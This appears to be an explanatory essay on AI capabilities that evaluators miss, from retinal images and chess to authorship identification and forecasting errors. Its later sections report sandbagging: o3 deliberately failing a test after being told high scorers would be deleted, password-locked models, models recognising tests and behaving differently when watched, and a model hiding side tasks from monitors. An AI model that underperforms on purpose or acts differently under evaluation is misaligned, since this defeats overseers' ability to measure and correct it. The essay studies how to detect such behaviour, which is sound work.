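Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the back of the eye. They trained networks on images from 284,335 patients to predict several risk factors, including age, sex, blood pressure and smoking. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and age to within about three years on average.

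Some of the photographs dated from 2007, so the information had been in stored images for a decade. Doctors had been examining retinas for much longer, but the kind of network used to find the pattern was only a few years old.

Other researchers took a while to confirm the result. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated it. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93, but accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.80 with a mixed group of hospital patients. The ability is real, but it depends more on the patients and photographs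 than the first result suggested.

Predicting sex from retinal images is also not entirely beyond people. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance when they guess a patient's sex by looking at the retina. But *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults from features that eye doctors already knew how to measure, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of blood vessels. Specialists could have found much of the pattern by measuring these features and analyzing them statistically, but they had no medical reason to look because they already knew their patients' sex.

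### Chess in game notation

In 2023, people shared funny videos of ChatGPT confidently making illegal chess moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that, with the right prompt, it could play at a rating of around 1000. The programmer Grant Slatton had hoped to build a bot of about that strength with GPT-4, but it lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead. Detailed prompts and descriptions of the board did not help.

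Slatton (2023) reported on 18 September that a new OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess at an Elo rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. In Slatton's tests, the model beat a version of the chess program Stockfish rated 1700, lost respectably to one rated 2000, and made no illegal moves.

This model continued a text instead of holding a conversation as ChatGPT does. A user could give it the opening moves in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and it would write the next move as though completing the record of a game. Carlini notes that earlier machine-learning systems had to be explicitly designed to play games in order to play well, whereas this model was built to write English.

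Users discovered that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess within about a day of its release. They took longer to notice the ability in the chat models, which people had already tested and dismissed. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a summary of tests by the blogger dynomight, reports that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played far better than the other 12 models tested. Dynomight's possible explanations included that it had seen more chess games in training and that training for conversation destroys the skill.

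The second explanation is too strong. Willison (2024) describes follow-up experiments in which a model played much better when it was given three worked examples, or when it was asked to repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. At least some of the skill had therefore survived, and the usual prompts had failed to bring it out.

OpenAI may also have been less surprised than its users. According to Willison, it included chess games in GPT-4's training data, but only those of players rated 1800 or higher. Somebody at the company had considered the quality of the games, but outsiders cannot tell from this whether anyone there tested how well the model played.

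### Predicting the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, but for years hardly anyone measured how well people do this. A 2020 presentation on GPT-3 suggested that people were better at it, with a perplexity of about 12 compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. A perplexity of 12 means being as unsure as someone choosing between 12 equally likely words.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the figure for human performance at next-token prediction to a study in which people rated how human sentences sounded but did not predict any words. Researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings of text from weak models and extended it far beyond the data.

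Shlegeris and colleagues built an online game in which 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each token before seeing it. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people played for roughly five hours, and their scores stayed between 26% and 32%.

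In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely, and the researchers used their answers to estimate human perplexity. People again did worse than small models, though some found the scoring confusing, and the interface let them choose from only 11 levels of confidence.

A separate 2022 study of a podcast transcript found a smaller difference, with people predicting 28% of the next words correctly and GPT-2 predicting 36%. GPT-2 was about three years old before anyone made a good comparison between people and language models on next-word prediction, the task these models are trained on.

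Some of the models' lead came from unfamiliar tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge, and that good predictions do not show that a model can plan. The models still predict the next token better, but both objections are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-2 understood English better than people did. People write more coherently than GPT-2 despite predicting worse, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a good predictor must also judge how likely all the others are.

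### What users discover after release

Developers said early on that they did not know everything their models could do. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. While training GPT-3, OpenAI staff unexpectedly found that it could speak Italian and write Python code. They learned from a user's tweet that it could build websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a company has to release a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities, and worried that a developer could create a model skilled at cyberattacks without knowing it.

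When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". In the same comment, quoted by Willison, Clark said he expected people to discover the model's abilities together over the coming years. Clark was writing about a competitor's model and could not know what OpenAI had found in private. But something similar had happened with GPT-3, when users discovered step-by-step prompting long after OpenAI built the model.

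A million users are more likely than a small test to encounter a rare ability. If an ability shows up in one conversation in a million, it has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 random test conversations but a 63% chance of appearing in a million, though somebody still has to notice it.

A more recent example is identifying the author of an anonymous text. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 125 words of her unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy and asked who had written it. Piper (2026) reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. It also recognised her writing in a school progress report, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Piper turned off the model's memory, and a friend got the same result on his own computer.

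Other people soon reported similar results. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) found that the model could identify him, although he considers himself a very minor internet figure. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), the journalist Tom Chivers succeeded with a passage from his 2019 book, but the book might have been in the model's training data. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes the evidence as anecdotal.

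One of Piper's readers suggested that the model might guess her name too readily because she is known for playing this game. A fair test would include unpublished work by many writers with a similar style and count how often the model wrongly named Piper. She tried passages by friends who had published little. The model failed to identify them but often named other people from the same circle, including Piper once. It seems to recognise a group's style as well as an individual's, so some of its correct answers may be less precise than they look.

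Piper noticed the ability quickly because she had been testing for it. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) quotes her saying she keeps secret benchmarks and reveals them only when a model passes. Earlier models had generally given her flattering wrong answers. An evaluator can keep a secret test for any ability that models do not yet have, but has to think of the ability first.

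Developers may already know about an ability that surprises the public. In 2025, many people were alarmed to learn that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) reports that OpenAI replied that the model's visual reasoning could help identify locations in emergencies, so the company evidently knew about the ability by then. Such skills can weaken in newer models. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that some versions of GPT-5 were less accurate than older models at locating photographs.

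### Using models to search for abilities

A developer can have one model invent tests for another instead of waiting for users to discover what it can do. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls the first model the scientist and the second the subject. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task, written as a program with instructions and a way to score the answers. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the software records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

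Lu and colleagues first used GPT-4o both to invent tasks and to attempt them. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks, at about 10 cents each, on subjects from legal interpretation to codebreaking. It solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented the tasks for GPT-4o instead, it produced 2,873, including more unusual ones, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. What a search finds therefore depends heavily on which model invents the tasks.

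People who reviewed a sample found 92% of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgments usually matched the automatic grades, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines the share of passing grades that were right with the share of correct answers that passed, and 1 is perfect). The automatic grader passed slightly too many answers, and its grades matched the reviewers' less often on very difficult tasks. A search for unexpected strengths is most likely to go wrong on those tasks, because the most impressive successes are also the hardest to check.

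Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views, and they present its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But on a natural reading, the object is seven units tall in the front view and five in the side view, so no object fits both. GPT-4o's answer, which the grader apparently credited, also contradicts itself by describing a pyramid three units high with a total height of five.

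### Estimating what remains unseen

Evaluators can also estimate how much they have missed without finding it. The method, called Good–Turing estimation, comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of abilities that appeared exactly once in N trials, the chance that the next trial will show a new one is approximately

f₁ / N.

If 50 abilities each appeared exactly once in 1,000 trials, the chance is about 5%.

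Suppose that each trial shows at most one ability, and that ability i appears with probability pᵢ. The number of abilities that appear exactly once in N trials is then, on average,

Σ N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1).

Dividing the expected number of abilities seen exactly once by N gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Each term is the chance that a trial shows ability i and the other N − 1 trials do not, so the sum is the chance that a trial shows something new. Abilities seen once are informative because the evaluator nearly missed them.

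The estimate assumes that every trial, including the next one, is drawn independently and at random from the same population of tasks. A random sample of customers' conversations might come close to meeting this assumption. Automated discovery violates it because the scientist model reads earlier tasks and tries to propose something different. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of its proposals were still new, which suggests that the search was far from finished. It does not mean that one in five customer conversations would reveal a new ability.

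Customers also copy prompts from each other and change their habits, so last month's conversations may not predict next month's well. Attackers will deliberately try things that customers never do, so an estimate from ordinary use could be accurate for customers but almost useless for predicting misuse.

Even when the assumption holds, a 5% chance of a discovery doesn't show how many abilities are left to find. It could come from 500 abilities that each appear once in 10,000 trials, or from 50,000 that each appear once in a million. The figure also depends on how finely the evaluator divides abilities, since counting Italian poems and Italian letters separately will usually produce more abilities seen only once. The evaluator also has to recognise an ability when it appears. A thousand chess games played in ordinary conversation would have produced many illegal moves and no sign that the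 model could play at an 1800 rating.

### Does hindsight exaggerate these cases?

Before anyone finds an ability, testing for it is just one of countless tests researchers could run. They could equally have tested whether a network can tell a patient's blood group or native language from an X-ray, and most such tests would probably find nothing. Once someone has found the ability, it seems obvious that others should have looked for it. People also tend to retell the successes. The networks that recognised race from chest X-rays are much more famous than the one that could not recognise it from knee X-rays.

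Weaknesses can go unnoticed for a long time too. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* describes how two researchers found, after ChatGPT's release, that it could not repeat certain strange words. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute". Lu and colleagues mention that people often discover failures such as miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" by using a model rather than by benchmarking it. A fair comparison would record when people found each of a large set of strengths and weaknesses in the same models, rather than rely on a handful of memorable cases.

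There is still reason to expect many strengths to take longer to find than weaknesses. Users often see the failure when they ask for something a model cannot do, but an ability that nobody asks for may leave no visible sign. In the X-ray work, researchers found the weakness first. They could find the differences in diagnostic accuracy by comparing the networks' ordinary results across racial groups, but they had to train a new layer to learn that a diagnostic network also held information about race.

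## Can evaluators tell when a model is hiding ability?

An evaluator who tests for an ability may still miss it if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability on a test. The developer may intend this, since a company could train a model to do badly on safety tests so that it can release the model with fewer restrictions. The model may also intend it, in the limited sense that its score drops because of something about the situation, such as a sign that high scores will have bad consequences, rather than because the task is too hard.

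A refusal differs from sandbagging because the model declines openly. A short or careless answer is not sandbagging if the model answers that way regardless of the stakes. Ordinary under-elicitation results from the evaluator using an inadequate prompt, tools or budget.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts sandbagging with other risks from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its developer's. The usual fear is that a misaligned model will escape notice because it still scores well. A sandbagging model scores badly, so training that rewards high scores should counteract sandbagging, which gives evaluators one advantage.

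### Why feigned weakness is harder to catch

A model that feigns strength has to produce answers that an evaluator can check, whereas a model that feigns weakness only has to make the mistakes a weaker model would make. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions in a test but responds exactly as an honest model with 50% accuracy would. The two models are then equally likely to produce any given set of results, so asking more questions will never help tell them apart.

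Evaluators can detect cruder sandbagging when a model scores well below chance. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 10 or fewer. A model that scores 10 has almost certainly used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them, unless the marking is wrong. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss.

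### Models with a password

To measure how well a detection method works, researchers make models that they know are hiding an ability. A password-locked model, for example, does well on certain tasks if the prompt contains a particular piece of text, and badly if it does not. Researchers can confirm that the model still has the ability by including the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, by further training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. A few good answers were often enough to recover the ability, even when they covered only part of the subject. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and trainers reward the better ones, so the trainers must be able to judge answers but don't have to supply them. This also often worked, but less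 reliably, probably in part because trainers can only reward successes that occur. If a locked model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at all in 1,000 attempts.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with less demanding methods, such as prompting and activation steering. It also introduced a second kind of locked model, made by circuit-breaking, that resists elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds, but activation steering, which pushes a model's internal signals in a chosen direction as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant models. Combining methods seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it. Results differed between the two tasks, so a method's success on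 one kind of test doesn't show that it will work on another.

Real evaluators are also worse off than these researchers because they don't know the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password would not need to elicit anything, so the study does not use it. Instead, it compares a locked model's internal activity in normal use with its activity when researchers write the first words of its answer, which partly restores the ability.

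### The auditing game

In December 2025, researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published a more realistic test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. A red team prepared five language models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Cedar did worse than it could on many tests, and Oak only on a set of computer-security challenges. Baobab, Maple and Yew did not sandbag, but the red team had given some of the models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages, to confuse the investigators. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models, and then another 80 in which it could also train them. The table shows how confident the blue team was that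 each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%. It got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. The rules encouraged exaggeration, so the percentages are not careful estimates. Five models are also too few to show that the team did worse than chance, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. But the team's main mistake in the first phase, reporting that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", was serious.

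#### Reading the answers

The blue team started with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They read records of the tests and had AI tools search them for suspicious mistakes. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's records, because its errors resembled those of a weaker model. One question listed furniture and musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked how many instruments there were. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one instrument, included the chairs and answered 8. A small honest model also got the question wrong.

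Some models that were not sandbagging also drew suspicion. Yew was a small model that the red team had padded to look much larger. It performed as a small model should, but the investigators expected more and mistook its failures for sandbagging. One of their AI tools flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half.

The team also tried 16 instructions on the models, from ordinary encouragement to Bible verses, and looked for large improvements. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did. Luck may have contributed, because the team could not repeat each combination often enough to be sure of the results. If a model has an even chance of solving each of the security test's 78 challenges and takes the test 16 times, its best score will typically be about 10 points above its average. The blue team correctly suspected Oak on that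 test after seeing a gain of 8 points, but a gain of that size was weak evidence.

In a practice round with simpler models, the same methods had identified one of two sandbagging models with no false positives. They can therefore work when nobody has tried hard to defeat them.

#### Looking inside the model

White-box methods examine a model's internal signals. The blue team used linear probes, which compute a score as a weighted sum of these signals. The team fitted the probes to distinguish a model's signals when told to play an honest character from its signals when told to play a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high dishonesty scores on many of the tests, so they were probably the best method available in the first phase.

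The investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives also raised the probes' scores, which made Baobab, an honest model, look deceptive, and the probes did not work on Oak. After the game, researchers who knew which models were sandbagging tried probes fitted specifically to sandbagging and got similar results. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal signals into features people can interpret. They found some suspicious features this way, but it is unclear whether the method would also have flagged the honest models.

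#### Training on a single example

In the second phase, the blue team took each model it had time for, trained it on one correct solution to a task from a test, and measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar's score rose most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most, and ended up higher than with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges. When researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

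But the training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and a small honest model used for comparison gained 10 on a reasoning test. A worked solution can show a model what kind of answer the test requires, even if the model was hiding nothing. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example. Even Oak's gain was misleading. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so the other 22 or so presumably came from the ordinary benefits of training.

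False alarms like these are a bigger problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags, and a method flags 90% of the sandbagging models and 10% of the other models. Only about 8% of the flagged models will then be sandbagging.

Training a model on one test and measuring its gain on another helped expose Cedar but not Oak, which sandbagged on only one test. Training the models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero but did not help expose the sandbaggers, whose scores on other tests generally fell instead of rising.

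An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to detect sandbagging, because training on a correct example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that outside testers often cannot train the models they test, and that messy, open-ended tasks may have no perfect solution to use as an example. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning.

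### Adding noise

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no worked examples. It relies on the idea that sandbagging takes an extra mechanism inside the model, which small random changes may disrupt before they do much damage to the ability.

The evaluator first gives the model a multiple-choice test. She then changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, by replacing each weight w that she selects with

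w′ = w + ε,

where ε is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. She repeats the test, goes back to the original weights, and tries again with new random numbers and larger values of σ. An honest model should do steadily worse as the noise increases. A sandbagging model may do better at first, and then worse once the noise is strong enough to damage its ability.

A simple formula shows why. Let L be the score when the model is sandbagging, C the score it could reach at a given level of noise if it were not, and u the share of questions on which the sandbagging mechanism still works. The measured score is then

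S = u × L + (1 − u) × C.

Suppose L is 30% and C is 80% without noise. If moderate noise lowers C to 65% but also lowers u from 1 to 0.4, the measured score rises from 30% to 51%. With very strong noise, the model is only guessing, and its score on four-option questions falls to about 25%.

Tice and colleagues found this unusual rise in several models that they had instructed or fine-tuned to sandbag, and not in normal models. Noise also restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to. That case is closer to natural behaviour than the others. A rise shows that something was holding the score down, but the cause could be an unhelpful habit rather than sandbagging.

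Adding noise to a model's weights cannot work if the noise destroys the ability as quickly as it destroys the mechanism that hides it. It also requires access to the weights. Tice and colleagues call the signal reliable, but fuzzing, a related method that adds noise to a model's internal activations instead, gave less clear results on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried fuzzing only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They concluded that with great effort it might have come close to the results of training, but with false alarms, possibly because it also detected ordinary under-elicitation.

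### Sandbagging without special training

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers made to underperform. It shows what evaluators could detect, but not how often models sandbag without being made to.

The best-known case without such training comes from a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score. Nobody had told it to preserve itself, but the researchers' note gave it a reason to fail. The case shows that a model could sandbag without being trained to, in a situation designed to tempt it. It is weak evidence about ordinary tests, which come with no such note.

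Evaluators caught o3 because they could read its reasoning, which later models may not reveal as clearly. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic (2026) reports that it found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company. But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at carrying out side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

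How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how much the monitoring would catch. If monitors check n independent runs, would notice a share c of any sandbagging, and find none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / (n × c).

With 10,000 runs, the limit is 0.03% if the monitors are perfect and 3% if they would catch only one case in 100. Nobody knows c, the share of cases monitors would catch, for natural sandbagging, because researchers have too few confirmed cases to measure it. That share may also be falling. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaving AI agents were weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than expected.

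### Do models know when they are being tested?

A model that sandbags only in tests must be able to recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

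It is harder to say how often this happens. O'Brien cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, compared with 72% for the model before it. These figures mean little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that assumed every interaction was a test would identify every evaluation. Opus 4.6 mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators who rely on such comments will miss most cases. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 commented on being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

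Anthropic also checks whether a model is aware of being tested without saying so. In an automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator examines internal signals from each conversation, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

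In an outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the experiment tested one sentence in one task.

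Fable 5.2 behaved better when told about the test, but this is not evidence that it hid any ability. A model that stops cheating may get a lower score, and the lower score would be more accurate. The experiment does cast doubt on whether good conduct in a test predicts good conduct elsewhere. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about this question. Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests and newer models behaved better, which could be because training improved or because the models knew they were being tested.

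Recognising a test does not by itself make a model do badly. Models score very well on exams with numbered questions, which are obviously tests, partly because their training rewards high scores. Some also do extremely well on tests of dangerous abilities, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's Zero Energy network, so they cannot have been hiding those abilities.

Sandbagging therefore threatens conclusions that a model lacks an ability much more than conclusions that it has one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Sandbagging could not have produced the evidence for the first judgment, because that evidence consists of abilities the model showed. The second judgment, which Anthropic says it holds with some uncertainty, depends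 partly on the model's shortcomings being real.

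## Is underestimating AI really the more common error?

Evaluators can underestimate a model because of weak elicitation, faulty grading or sandbagging, and overestimate it because of loopholes, leaked answers or fluent nonsense. Listing these causes doesn't show which error is more common. Better evidence comes from cases where people committed to a judgement that later proved right or wrong.

These judgements concern three quantities that people often confuse. Present ability is what a system can reliably do now. Future ability is what systems will be able to do by a given date. Practical usefulness is how much people gain from using AI, which also depends on regulations, working habits and how much of a job the system can take over. A hospital manager in 2016 could have underestimated how well AI would read X-rays and still been right to keep hiring radiologists.

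### Forecasts of future ability

Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks since at least 2021. In August of that year, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores for June 2022. Forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored 50%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57%, but the best model scored 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test that uses images altered to fool the model.

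The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a larger 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in the subject or superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The table shows the probabilities they gave to AI developments that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
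| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

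The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended each question's current trend.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested directly for errors in both directions. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into a probability distribution for each question. If x is the value that actually occurred, Prieto calculated

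F(x) = the forecast probability of a value no higher than x.

With unbiased forecasts, these numbers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, forecasters expected too little. Across all 69 questions with clear answers, Prieto found no evidence of bias. But the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. The benchmarks are more relevant to AI ability, since some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that hardly anyone uses for AI, and the number of papers depends partly on conference dates.

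People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
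| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that errors in the questions explained the shortfall, because it thought only 5–10% of them had any. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the questions, which would limit a perfect programmer to about 84%. The forecast may therefore have been too high more because of faulty questions than because forecasters overestimated the models.

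In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months. Todd also underestimated progress, despite having argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 40% a year early.

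Models had reached 94% by September 2026, but Epoch AI had corrected or removed 42% of the original problems in June. That score is partly due to the improved test, although Todd's forecast was too low even on the original version.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

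The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had to raise its estimate of how quickly AI is improving at cyberattacks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI describes these trends as summaries of past results rather than predictions, but anyone who had used them to plan would have underestimated the new models.

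The best-known forecast to overestimate AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario predicted for 21 months after publication would take 32 months. However, the grade depends on how they calculate it. Time horizons had grown slightly faster than their model's central projection, but only 66% as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

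Forecasters have therefore usually underestimated future benchmark scores, and the main exceptions are people who expected extremely fast progress. This does not show that forecasters have a permanent bias. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so many forecasts fell between the faster trend and the older, slower one. That compromise was reasonable, but the faster trend held, so the forecasts were too low on one benchmark after another. If progress had slowed, the same forecasters would have been too optimistic on almost every benchmark.

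### Two announcements about Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Two announcements about them show how giving AI false credit might make people slower to believe in a real ability. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post after many people mocked it.

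Seven months later, an internal OpenAI model really did settle an Erdős problem. If someone places n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In 1946, Erdős showed that a suitable grid gives about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and the model disproved this. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

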